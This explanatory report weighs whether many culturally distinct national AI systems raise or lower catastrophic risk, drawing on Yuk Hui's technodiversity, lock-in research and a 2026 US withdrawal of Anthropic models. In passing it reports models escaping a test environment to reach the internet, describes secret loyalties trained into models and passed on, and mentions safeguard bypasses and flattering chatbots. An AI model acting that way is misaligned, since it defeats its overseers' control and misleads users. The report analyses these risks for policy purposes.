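# Whether culturally distinct AI systems lower or raise catastrophic risk

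## What is being compared, and which catastrophes are meant

A few American and Chinese companies build most of the artificial intelligence (AI) models that hold conversations, write software and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Governments and researchers elsewhere have begun to build their own, partly so that the technology reflects their languages and values. Some writers expect a world with a mix of such models to be safer than one where AI is uniform, while others expect more developers to create more chances of disaster.

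This report compares two possible worlds. In the first, nearly everyone uses the same two or three models, which closely resemble one another. This is a monoculture, a term from farming, where one disease can ruin every field if they all grow the same variety. A flaw in a shared model reaches all its users at once, but so does a repair. In the second world, each large region runs its own models, which local institutions train on local texts and according to local ideas of what a machine should refuse to do. A flaw may well stay inside one region, but say ten developers now have to get safety right instead of two or three, and none of them can repair the others' models.

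The question is which of these worlds carries less catastrophic risk, meaning the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, permanent loss of human control, or lasting domination by a few. Some philosophers use a stricter standard. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, writes about existential catastrophe, which the philosopher Toby Ord defines as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Extinction and a permanent dystopian dictatorship both meet that standard. A pandemic that killed a hundred million people would be catastrophic but not existential if civilisation recovered.

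### Four routes to catastrophe

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, name four dangers: misuse, loss of control, authoritarian lock-in and war. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and regard loss of control as the default result of building AI far more capable than people. The list is useful even to readers who don't share that view.

Misuse means people causing great harm with a system, for instance by making a biological weapon. Barnett and Scher include careless users as well as malicious ones. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

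Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as one or more AI systems operating outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". Using evidence from before December 2025, they judged that the systems of the time were not capable of this but were improving in relevant areas. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed the first publicly known case of models escaping an isolated testing environment and gaining unauthorised internet access, according to *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

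A small group might also use AI to seize power and hold it indefinitely. Barnett and Scher give the example of a stable, global authoritarian regime. A related worry is value lock-in, in which one set of values becomes so entrenched that later generations cannot change it. That could happen without a coup if everyone came to rely on AI systems with the same outlook.

The remaining route is a war between states that use AI, or a crisis that escalates into one. A government that expects a rival to gain a decisive military advantage from AI might sabotage the rival's project, and the rival might retaliate.

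Keeping these routes separate matters because a change that lowers one risk can raise another. Barnett and Scher rate several possible futures on all four. In one, a US national project, the government races to establish unilateral control over AI. They rate it low on misuse but high on loss of control, war and lock-in. In another, much like the present world, private companies compete under light regulation. They rate this one high on misuse and loss of control, and middling on war and lock-in. These ratings are their own judgements. They favour neither future and argue for an international halt.

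Bales describes a "polycrisis" in which several harms from AI, such as disinformation and wider access to weapons, make each other worse until their combined effect is catastrophic. The model assumes that no single actor dominates the world, so on this account catastrophe is possible even where many governments and companies share power.

### What "plurality" can mean

People who call for a plurality of AI systems may mean different things. The most visible kind of plurality is a larger number of companies. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American frontier companies with a changing group of dozens in China. By that measure China already has plenty of plurality, although all those companies answer to one government.

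Models can also differ in how many languages they handle well. A new model may work well in Thai or Amharic where earlier ones did not. Two models that work in different languages can still give the same advice, so this difference is separate from a difference in values, which concerns what a model recommends, what it refuses, and whose interests it puts first when they conflict.

AI systems can also differ in technical design. Most leading models use the transformer, a type of network that weighs how much each part of a text bears on the others. Falcon H1 Arabic, from the United Arab Emirates, combines the transformer with a different design called Mamba, according to Middle East AI News' *Falcon H1 tops new global sovereign AI index*. The position paper *Model Plurality* divides the technical side into data, architecture, training method and the wider ecosystem, and argues for variety in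 all four.

AI systems can differ in more than their values and design. Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, points out that they also impose categories that determine what counts as a harm, a benefit or valid evidence. Two models could disagree on a moral question and still share the categories used to pose it. The philosopher Yuk Hui addresses this deeper kind of difference with the term technodiversity, which refers to technologies that differ in their underlying ideas and purposes.

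Indonesia's Sahabat-AI is distinct in some of these senses but not in others. Osawa, a reporter for The Information, recounts that the telecom operator Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison and the technology firm GoTo launched it in November 2024 for Bahasa Indonesia, the country's official language. Osawa also quotes the complaint that a model built by the US or China "will have bias". Sahabat-AI brought in new companies and served a different language. But Chavez (2026) notes in *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* that its makers built it on Llama, a family of models that the American company Meta lets anyone download. The underlying design is therefore Meta's, and the values can be too, except where later training has changed them, because adding a language does not by itself replace them.

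This kind of inheritance can be hard to undo. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), a paper on AI search systems under national control, gives the example of a Chinese model that may deny the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989, in line with the Communist Party's position. Retraining can correct the behaviours that researchers test, but other unwanted behaviours may remain.

A culturally distinct AI system is one whose data, values, purposes or technical design come from a particular society, and which behaves differently from other systems as a result. The definition includes behavior because a local origin does not guarantee that a system will behave differently, or even that it will have local knowledge. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (2025) compared ten language models across six countries and found cases in which homegrown models did significantly worse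 than foreign ones on the home country's language and culture.

### How a local model is made from a foreign one

A model is a large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers set these numbers in stages. In the first, pretraining, they feed the model enormous amounts of text and other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights each time the model makes a mistake. This produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but no particular style of behavior.

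Pretraining is the expensive part of building an AI system. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars and takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. National efforts are usually smaller. According to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, a consortium led by SK Telecom trained South Korea's A.X K1 from scratch on about 10 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), using at most 1,536 Nvidia chips for about 73 days.

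Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of data, which adapts the model to a task, a language or a style of answering. Developers may show the model good answers to imitate, or have people rate its answers and reward the ones they prefer. Much of what users experience as a model's character comes from this stage.

Developers also add safeguards to stop a model from giving dangerous help or acting harmfully. Some are built into the weights by fine-tuning the model to refuse certain requests. Others operate outside the model, such as filters that block harmful questions and answers, or monitoring that lets a company spot a suspicious customer and cut off access.

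The difference matters when a company releases a model. The filters and monitoring stay in place if the company keeps the weights private and lets customers send requests to its servers. But if it publishes the weights, anyone can download, run and modify the model, and the company cannot recall copies that others have made. Most of these open-weight models are not fully open source, because the developer keeps back the training data and code.

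A team that wants a local model can avoid most of the expense by downloading a foreign base model, continuing its pretraining on texts in the team's own languages, and fine-tuning it on locally suitable answers. Singapore's SEA-LION team does this with data from 13 regional languages, according to Fulcrum's *Advancing Southeast Asia's AI Future Through Sovereign AI Models*. The adapted model starts with whatever refusals the original developer trained into the weights, and the local team's training may strengthen or weaken them. The download does not include the original developer's monitoring, so the local team must supply its own.

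Distillation is a less direct way for one model to inherit from another. Developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a more powerful "teacher". They do not need the teacher's weights, so even a closed model can pass on some of its abilities.

### Who builds models at the end of 2026

The leading companies are American, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best Chinese open-weight models are some months behind. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted how many days open-weight models took to match scores that proprietary models had already reached. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China's Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. The Chinese gap may widen. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible lag at up to nine months,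 citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

Elsewhere, most activity is called sovereign AI, meaning AI that domestic institutions build, usually with state backing, as a national alternative to foreign models. CNAS's index uses a broader definition that includes any government-backed initiative with an explicit national purpose and material public investment in computing, models or data. By mid-2026 it listed 184 projects in 67 countries. Only 32 per cent of the projects involve models, while 59 per cent involve infrastructure such as data centres. A national data centre that runs an unmodified Llama on American chips could qualify as sovereign, but it would not make AI systems more culturally distinct.

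The models often share a base. Of the 25 model projects that disclose one, 14 use Llama. Alibaba's Qwen, a Chinese family, serves as a base in Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates. About 40 per cent of national model projects now train from scratch, partly because governments fear that foreign suppliers may cut them off. CNAS finds that all of these lag far behind the frontier. About two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Moonshot's Kimi K3.

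National models can still be useful. The Swiss canton of Ticino fine-tuned Apertus, which Switzerland trained from scratch, and the fine-tuned version translates confidential documents better than Meta's Llama Scout. Chavez also found that 43 of 50 government-backed language-model projects had released their weights in some open form or announced that they would, so a model made for one country can become the base for another country's model.

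### The benefits and costs that each side claims

Supporters of many distinct systems argue that variety brings resilience, because if one system fails, others keep working. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work by the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) say that open-weight models reduce dependence on any single point of failure. They also warn that when many applications are built on a few base models, there is a risk of correlated failure, in which different systems fail on the same occasions more often than chance would produce.

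Supporters also see variety as a check on value lock-in. *Model Plurality* presents it as a condition for human values to keep evolving. Supporters also want to avoid a single point of control, where one actor's decision affects everyone who depends on that actor. Concern about this grew when the US government blocked access to Anthropic's Fable model. According to Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, people abroad mainly took the episode as proof of an American "kill switch".

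Critics expect standards to fragment, with each jurisdiction testing and licensing models in its own way. A developer whose model failed in one jurisdiction could then release it from another. Bengio and colleagues find that developers' approaches to reducing risk already vary widely.

Critics also expect local models to have weaker safeguards. Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning on harmless data can unintentionally make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that the risks of an open-weight model spread internationally and irreversibly, so a weak safeguard in one country is a problem for others.

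Critics also object that each new national project may give rival governments a reason to hurry, which would leave developers less time to test models before releasing them.

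## Yuk Hui's case for many technologies

Yuk Hui, a philosopher of technology at Erasmus University Rotterdam who also trained as a computer engineer, thinks countries race because they all want the same technology. Critics of national AI projects assume instead that competition grows with the number of competitors. On Hui's account, ten national versions of one kind of machine would solve nothing, but technologies with different purposes might help. Hui makes the argument briefly in the essay *For a Planetary Thinking* (2020) and at length in the book *Machine and Sovereignty* (2024).

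The book is only partly about AI. Much of it deals with the political philosophy of G. W. F. Hegel and Carl Schmitt, and its chapter on war is more about how people think of technology than about drones or AI weapons. Applying the book's ideas to AI therefore takes some guesswork.

### Cosmotechnics

Hui starts from the idea that technology always carries a worldview. In the interview *Singularity Vs. Daoist Robots* (2020), he calls this cosmotechnics, a way of making and using things that unites a picture of the universe with ideas about how people ought to live in it. For example, Hui describes modern Western medicine as applying science to the body mechanically. Traditional Chinese medicine tries to foster harmony within the body, and it shares its vocabulary, such as yin and yang, with Chinese cosmology.

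Hui sees an older difference behind this. Chinese thinkers treated dao, the "way" that runs through all things, as inseparable from qi, the tool, and this both encouraged and restrained the growth of technology in China. In the West, people came to use tools to overcome nature. Hui concedes that such broad contrasts have exceptions. The medical example shows that two societies can work on the same problem with different ideas of success. It can't show which treatment cures more patients, and Hui doesn't offer it for that purpose.

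Hui wants people to take up modern technology again from a local point of view and change it in the process, rather than go back to traditional techniques.

### The wheel and the knife

If every technology belongs to some worldview, the similarity of so many tools is puzzling. Hui frames this problem as an antinomy, Immanuel Kant's term for two opposed claims that both seem well supported. The thesis is that technology is universal among humans, because people everywhere use it to store memory outside the body and free their organs for other work. The antithesis is that technology is not universal, because particular cosmologies enable and constrain it in ways that go beyond usefulness, so there are many cosmotechnics rather than a single technology.

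Hui keeps both claims by drawing on André Leroi-Gourhan, a French anthropologist who distinguished technical tendencies from technical facts. A technical tendency can appear anywhere because it reflects the laws of nature, so no civilisation uses a square or triangular wheel. A technical fact is the form a tendency takes among a particular people in a particular place. Inuit use different knives to cut up whales and caribou, and Japanese knives differ again. Materials, climate and custom each explain part of this variety. Leroi-Gourhan traced the handle of a Lappish spoon to religious tradition, and the bowl of a Japanese one to a shell that people once tied to a stick. Hui adds cosmology to these causes, and treats tendency and fact as two forces that are always at work, one making technologies alike and the other making them differ.

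Language models show both forces. Laboratories in California, Beijing and Abu Dhabi all use the transformer, just as people everywhere use round wheels, but how models respond to political questions varies by country.

Cultural variety may not make AI safer, because the abilities that make AI dangerous probably don't depend much on culture. Biology works the same way everywhere, so a model that knew enough of it to help someone make a pathogen would be dangerous whatever cosmology had shaped it. Hui could answer that a society with other purposes might never build such a model, but the argument would then depend on whether societies are free to leave powerful technologies unbuilt.

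### From sameness to war

Leroi-Gourhan noticed that societies absorb some foreign technologies and not others. In Hui's account, modernisation largely destroyed this selectiveness. The railway shortened journeys, but it also made products, tastes and values more alike. In the nineteenth century, East Asian countries imported Western technology because without it they faced defeat and colonisation. The historian Arnold Toynbee, whom Hui cites, thought they mistook it for a neutral force that they could control through their own traditions. Instead, speed and efficiency took priority over their traditional values.

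Countries that all pursue speed and efficiency can rank themselves on one scale, and any of them can fall behind. Hui writes that the homogenisation of technology creates a form of competition that leads only to an "apocalyptic sentiment", a desperation that many people now share. People who feel unable to affect what happens easily turn to nationalism, which intensifies the competition.

Hui relies on a 1914 speech by the French philosopher Henri Bergson to explain how this leads to war. Bergson thought of machines as artificial organs. He argued that humanity had acquired a vastly bigger body in the nineteenth century while its soul had stayed the same size, and he saw the First World War as a result of the mismatch. Hui calls the study of this relation between people and their technology organology. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Philosopher of technology Yuk Hui* (2026) summarises a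 July 2026 interview in which Hui extended the diagnosis to AI. Hui recalled that in 2017 both Silicon Valley and China accelerated their AI ambitions, and that Vladimir Putin said whoever controlled AI would control the world. He sees this as the hubris that Bergson warned of.

Hui also rejects the idea that the contest has a single end point. Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Catholic thinker of the early twentieth century, expected the technology enveloping the earth to merge into a "super brain". Hui reads this as one Western way of thinking spreading over the whole planet, and has the same complaint about the singularity, the moment when machine intelligence is supposed to surpass human intelligence. Hui's alternative is technodiversity, in which technologies would develop in different directions and there would be no single end point for everyone to race towards.

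This argument is relevant to two of the main routes to catastrophe, war and value lock-in, but has little bearing on the risk from a malicious user with a capable model.

Hui gives only weak support for the link between sameness and war. He mentions Germany in the First World War, Japan in the Second and Russia's invasion of Ukraine as cases where a nation identified itself with mechanical thinking and tried to remake the world accordingly, but acknowledges that historians usually explain the First World War by economics and politics. A fair test would include countries that shared their technology and stayed at peace, as France and Germany have since 1945. It would also include colonial conquests, in which the two sides often had very different technologies and the difference helped the invader. Formal models of when rivals in a technology race cut corners on safety are a better guide to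 this link than Bergson.

Hui acknowledges that standardisation also has benefits. The philosopher Bernard Stiegler, whom Hui often cites, pointed out that without a standard alphabet nobody could read Homer or Plato today. A shared technology can make it possible for people to argue with one another.

### Three kinds of diversity

Hui links technodiversity to biodiversity and noodiversity (from the Greek *nous*, mind), which is the variety of knowledge that originates in particular places, including their cosmologies, customs and values. Hui thinks that each kind of diversity depends on the others, but that technodiversity matters most. People keep a way of thinking alive through the tools they use every day, and those tools also shape how they treat the plants and animals around them. Pesticides, for example, act on the chemistry of insects in the same way everywhere, but Hui notes that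 the outcome ranges from beneficial to disastrous depending on where people spray them. Farmers who know only one technique will use it even where it does harm.

Conservation alone would not satisfy Hui, who says that people must constantly create diversity as well as maintain it.

Schmer-Galunder (2026), in *Culture in the Code*, extends the ecological comparison to AI with an example from forestry. In the eighteenth century, German foresters replanted woods with timber trees at exact intervals and removed the undergrowth. Timber production rose, and the method became a world standard. But the soil deteriorated without leaf litter, and the trees proved more vulnerable to disease and storms. The damage took several generations to show. Schmer-Galunder concludes that a lack of diversity in AI is a systemic risk, and cites Hui's term "technodiversity" for what is missing.

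The forest does show that a uniform system can outperform a mixed one for decades and still be the worse choice. But it failed for particular biological reasons, and researchers have to measure whether AI models share weaknesses in a comparable way.

Ecology also provides cases where adding a species does harm. Hui mentions that moving animals and plants to a new place can be disastrous for the life already there. Rats that reach an island for the first time, for example, may soon wipe out several other species. Whether a new species is dangerous depends on what it does to the others, and the same is true of a new AI system. A badly made AI system can also harm people in countries that never used it, whereas a diseased pine mostly harms its own forest.

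Some of Schmer-Galunder's evidence concerns AI directly. Shumailov and colleagues showed that when developers repeatedly train models on the output of other models, the models gradually lose the range of the original data, an effect researchers call model collapse. This is a good reason to keep varied human writing in the training data, but a weaker reason to expect fewer catastrophes, since models could become repetitive without causing one.

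### Whether a national language model counts

In the 2020 interview, Nathan Gardels, editor of the magazine *Noema*, suggested that the main signs of a Chinese cosmotechnics so far were gene-edited babies and the surveillance state. Hui replied that a better algorithm for China's social credit system, or better 5G, would still contribute to "the mono-technological culture of the present". A cosmotechnics rooted in Chinese thought would have to offer a new framework for what counts as progress.

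Most sovereign AI fails this test. Indonesia's Sahabat-AI is an adapted Llama. South Korea's A.X K1 has no foreign base model, but it is still a large language model, and higher scores on the usual benchmarks would not make it a different kind of technology. Falcon H1 Arabic has a better claim to being different in its engineering because of its mixed design, but it can still serve the same purposes as other models.

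Hui's criticism of multiculturalism leads to the same conclusion. Hui thinks multiculturalism reduces culture to whatever is free of technology, such as rituals, customs and cuisines, and allows variety only there. A chatbot that gets Thai table manners right but otherwise behaves like an American assistant largely fits this description. Government funding doesn't change that, because Hui says planetary thinking "is not nationalist thinking".

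It is harder to say what would pass. Kunstkritikk's *Planetary Thinking*, which introduces an interview with Hui, mentions forgotten techniques and new ways of dealing with technology that rest on different purposes. In *Machine and Sovereignty*, Hui adds the political condition that a community, perhaps no bigger than a town or village, should be able to develop its own digital environment instead of adapting to each new interface that a company imposes. Free and open-source software has made only a little progress towards this. Hui's example is Android, which many outside programmers contributed to while Google kept control over which applications stay. Open-weight models raise a similar doubt, because a team in Jakarta can change Llama as much as it likes, but Meta decides whether to release another version.

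History may offer better material than the present. A note in *Machine and Sovereignty* points to a volume Hui edited on cybernetics, the science of feedback and control that gave rise to some of today's ideas about AI. The volume aims to reconstruct how ideas in cybernetics developed in the Soviet Union, Poland, China, Japan and Latin America, as well as in the United States and France.

Today's national models are not what Hui means by technodiversity, so a government that wants money for a national chatbot can't claim Hui's support, and finding that these models are unsafe would not refute Hui. The claim that technodiversity lowers the risk of catastrophe is hard to test because nobody has yet built a technodiverse world.

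### The military objection

At the end of the chapter on war, Hui acknowledges that a locality, especially a nation, that goes its own way in technology may still have to develop weapons like everyone else's, because a neighbour could otherwise dominate or annihilate it. Revolutions face the same threat, as when the French army destroyed the Paris Commune of 1871 with help from Bismarck's Prussia.

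Hui first replies that if people keep thinking this way, they will be unable to imagine any future except self-destruction. That may be true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a bleak conclusion can still be correct.

Hui then appeals to freedom, arguing that people who can adopt a technology should also be able to renounce it, and that ecology in particular requires giving up military aggression. Most states have renounced biological and chemical weapons by joining the conventions against them. But the objection is about a country that renounces a technology alone, or that cannot tell whether its rivals have kept their word. With AI, such a country would want to know what is running in foreign data centres, and Hui proposes no way to find out.

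In a note, Hui cites Günther Anders, a philosopher of the nuclear age, who observed that the danger of atomic catastrophe would remain even if people destroyed every existing bomb, presumably because they would still know how to build more. Knowledge of how to train a powerful model would be just as hard to give up, which makes the problem worse.

The last part of the reply comes from Kant, who hoped that commerce would bring lasting peace. Countries that trade depend on one another, so each has a reason to restrain itself. According to Tan's review, *Yuk Hui, ‘Machine and Sovereignty’*, Hui takes from Kant the idea that a country that behaves badly loses its reputation, and others refuse to do business with it. This incentive works only while the country values the trade more than what it could gain by force.

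Hui's own writing gives reasons to doubt it. In the 2020 essay, Hui describes trade and colonisation as deeply intertwined, with colonisation now taking the form of the conquest of markets. Trade also spread the standardised technology that Hui blames for the contest, so more trade might reduce the variety it is supposed to protect. States also use their dependence on each other's trade to apply pressure, as the large trading partners China and the United States have done. In another note, Hui discusses the Mate 60 Pro, a phone that the Chinese company Huawei launched in 2023 despite American restrictions on microchips. Chinese citizens celebrated it as a national breakthrough, and Hui expected that the United States might respond with fiercer restrictions.

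Hui says that without imported technology, East Asian countries in the nineteenth century were "doomed to defeat and colonization". This is a historical example of the military objection, and the reply doesn't explain why a country that abstained from advanced AI would fare better. The reply works as a description of what all countries would have to do together, but it doesn't show how any single country could safely begin.

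### Diplomacy and sovereignty

Hui proposes that countries begin with epistemological diplomacy, meaning relations between peoples that centre on exchanging and developing different forms of knowledge. Ordinary diplomacy serves national interests, above all economic and military ones. Hui expects intellectuals and other producers of knowledge to start epistemological diplomacy sooner than diplomats, and wants universities to stop acting as talent factories for the technology industry. This could plausibly widen the range of things researchers try to build, but it is less clear how it would restrain a defence ministry.

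States therefore still have a role in Hui's account, and reviewers find this part of the book the least convincing. Hui argues that a sovereign state tends to make everything inside its borders uniform but can also shield its people from outside forces. He hopes to use this protective power against what the historian Lewis Mumford called the megamachine, a vast organisation of people and machines that works like a single device.

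De Boer (2025), in *Technology and the Task of Planetary Thought*, identifies a tension in Hui's proposal. Breaking the technological world into distinct fragments requires a sovereign act from outside the megamachine, yet Hui also says that sovereignty is losing its power to intervene as the megamachine grows. In AI this is a practical problem, since a government that rents its computing from a foreign company and buys its chips abroad has few ways to insist on a different kind of technology. De Boer accepts Hui's case that the nation-state is no longer an adequate response, but wants a more concrete account of which relations to technology are reasonable and which are arbitrary, without which the theory is difficult to act on.

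Tan worries that the system will absorb whatever differs from it. Hui puts hope in recursive systems, which return to themselves and change in response to unexpected events. Tan replies that such a system can also use each unexpected event to strengthen itself and become more closed. A simple example would be an AI company that buys local-language data from a community and adds it to its global model.

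Tan also discusses a scenario that Hui borrows from the Japanese philosopher Kojin Karatani, in which states give their military sovereignty to the United Nations as a gift. If many states did so, this would partly answer the military objection. Tan doubts that it would remain a gift, because once an international body uses the surrendered power, that power becomes another instrument within the same order. The scenario also does not explain why the strongest state would give up its weapons, and a promise from the weaker states would not protect them from it.

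### Hui on AI doom

Hui often writes of catastrophe but has little sympathy for the usual warnings about AI. In *ChatGPT, or the Eschatology of Machines*, Hui (2023) calls the singularity a myth, and a harmful one when people present it as the near future. Hui links fear of AI to eschatology, the religious doctrine of the end of the world, which the philosopher Karl Löwith had found in secular form in modern theories of history. Trains, cars and aeroplanes also frightened people, but few now expect to lose control of them. So rather than a pause in AI development, Hui recommends that people pause treating machines as imitation humans and use them as prostheses to help realise human potential.

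A fear can have religious origins and still be justified. The comparison with trains is also much weaker now that OpenAI's models have found their own way out of a test environment. Hui's own essay gives a reason to expect such behavior. He rejects the view that ChatGPT merely matches patterns, and describes modern machines as recursive, able to learn from contingent events and improve their own decisions, which trains can't do.

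*Machine and Sovereignty* is closer to the safety researchers' view than the essay is. Hui still dismisses the rebellious robots of science fiction, but writes that technological systems stop following the will of political leaders once they have a certain degree of autonomy, because the drive to rationalise and accumulate wealth propels them. The book quotes a 1960 warning by Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, that learning machines work much faster than people and that the mismatch could be disastrous. This amounts to a gradual loss of control, without a sudden takeover by machines.

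*Kant Machine* (2026), Hui's next book on these themes, asks whether machines can be moral and whether an algorithm for perpetual peace exists. Roome's *Book Review* calls it a rigorous counterweight to popular writing on AI safety, but finds its picture of moral life formal and solitary. Roome thinks the immediate danger comes from overburdened people who hand their moral judgement to a fluent system.

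Hui shares that concern. In the interview that Erasmus University Rotterdam summarises, Hui says that the debate over alignment, or making AI follow human norms, focuses on the wrong question. Norms differ between cultures and even within one country. A machine also lacks moral autonomy in Kant's sense, because it follows rules that others impose and can't give itself laws through reason. Hui concludes that people must not leave judgement to weapons that select their own targets or to chatbots that tell users what they want to hear.

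This is a strong argument against delegating a decision to kill. It is less persuasive against alignment research as a whole, because a system can refuse to help with a biological weapon by reliably following a rule, without having moral autonomy. Hui's point about differing norms also weakens the simplest case for culturally distinct AI, in which each country aligns a model with its own values. If people within one country disagree about those values, a national model has to favor some citizens' values over others'.

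## The case for many systems as a guard against lock-in and single control

People disagree about values even within one country, so it would be dangerous for anyone to impose a single set of values on everyone permanently. No ruler has managed this so far, because rulers died, their officials changed their minds, or foreign armies invaded. The political case for many AI systems rests on the fear that AI will remove these limits. This case requires less than Hui's, because the systems need not have new purposes as long as no single group controls all the capable ones.

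### How AI could make values permanent

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) explain how this could happen in *AGI and Lock-in*. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

A regime that wanted to lock in its values would first have to preserve them exactly. Written texts leave gaps, and nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about technology invented since. An AI system that had learned the regime's principles in detail could apply them to new cases, and computers can copy it without error. If each stored copy of a digit has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong, a machine that keeps three copies and follows the majority will be wrong about 3 times in 10,000, and one that keeps five will be wrong about once in 100,000. This assumes that copies fail independently, so the regime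 would also store them far enough apart that one earthquake couldn't destroy them all.

The regime could then use AI systems to carry out its wishes instead of human officials, who have wishes of their own. A system that keeps learning might drift from its original values, so the regime could restart an untouched copy whenever a hard case came up. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, compares this to raising the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution instead of asking the Supreme Court.

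Finally, the regime would have to keep others from interfering. Finnveden and colleagues think that an institution with uncontested military and economic power could prevent interference with enough surveillance to stop anyone from building a rival institution or weapons of mass destruction. The regime could then last for millions of years.

They argue that this is feasible but say little about how likely it is. They are less sure of the second step than of the other two, because nobody yet knows how to make AI reliably follow a chosen set of values. Failure at that step would not bring back ordinary politics, because AI systems with the wrong values might end up in charge instead. Historical evidence on how much rulers' mortality matters is mixed. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China,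 but an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer.

Forethought adds that lock-in doesn't have to be permanent from the start. A government that was secure for ten years could use that time to develop the means of staying in power for another twenty, then use those twenty years to secure forty more. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If he is right, the last chance to prevent permanent rule could come well before anyone has the technology to make rule permanent.

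Lock-in can also happen without a dictator. MacAskill expects most future minds to be AI systems whose preferences people choose. If people design them to share the moral views of the day, there may be no new generation to question those views.

### How rival systems would keep change possible

Finnveden and colleagues list four things that have brought down governments: foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, new technologies that favour different values, and rebellion. Foreign intervention, for example, ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years. A government with loyal AI could remove the dangers of succession and rebellion, whatever its neighbours did. But it could not rule out intervention by another country with comparable AI, or control which technologies that country developed.

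Foreign societies can also cause change without a war. According to Caplan, party members in the Soviet Union lost faith in their system partly because people elsewhere were obviously richer and happier. MacAskill similarly argues that moral progress often depends on people having to justify themselves to others who disagree, which a world dictator would never have to do. As long as people were free to use them, models with different values would keep opposing arguments in circulation.

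Outside pressure can be harmful. Japan had almost given up guns, but its government rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. That pressure stopped Japan from settling permanently into one way of life, but that way of life had been fairly peaceful.

Some kinds of permanence would be welcome, such as a lasting ban on weapons that could destroy civilisation. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a society may need some stability to prevent anyone from ever locking in bad values. Many independent systems make every kind of permanence harder to achieve, including these welcome kinds.

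### Seizing power with few helpers

Before anyone can lock in values, they have to gain power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains how AI could make that easier. A coup normally needs soldiers to follow orders and civil servants to keep the government running, so it fails if enough of them refuse. A leader who could replace them with AI would need only the few people who control the systems.

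Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI could help one person or a small group take control. First, a head of state might openly insist on AI systems, for instance in the army, that obey one person even when the orders are illegal. Second, someone inside an AI company might train a secret loyalty into a model, which would seem to serve its users until it had a chance to help the person it was loyal to. As AI does more of the work of building new AI, a model could pass such a loyalty on to its successors. Third, a small group might keep the most capable systems for itself and use them to plan, hack or design weapons better than any opponent can.

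Independent systems are a good defence against one group having exclusive access to AI, because its opponents would have comparable help. They are also some defence against secret loyalties, because an army that buys from several developers does not depend on the honesty of one and can use one company's models to inspect another's. But having several developers does nothing to stop a president from ordering five companies to supply models that all obey the president. Preventing that requires both laws and models trained to refuse illegal orders.

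A national AI project could therefore protect a country from foreign control but also make a coup at home easier. If the army, the police and the tax office all run on one sovereign model, whoever controls that model has leverage over all three. The risk of a coup depends more on the number of independent systems inside each country than on the number worldwide.

### The withdrawal of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US government showed how quickly one state can withdraw a leading AI system. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received an order at 5:21 pm Eastern time barring all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not separate foreign users from Americans at short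 notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models remained available.

The Commerce Department did this by requiring an export licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, calls the step unprecedented. The department had previously held that using software over the internet was not an export, because the user never receives the technology. An American customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

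Officials feared that attackers could bypass Fable's safeguards and use it to find software flaws. Anthropic replied that the technique it had seen was narrow, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a bypass.

On 26 June the department let a group of American organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls four days later, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic said it would give federal authorities its future frontier models to test before release.

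Foreign governments had little influence over any of this. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Fable 5 Withdrawal Exposes Sovereign AI Risks* describes Britain and the European Union lobbying for exemptions, amid reports that Washington would refuse the British request. In Nolan's *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (2026), a British member of parliament complains that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable. Nolan also reports that the EU gets more than 80 per cent of its technology and 70 per cent of its cloud computing from outside, and that the United States and China together control roughly 90 per cent of the world's AI computing.

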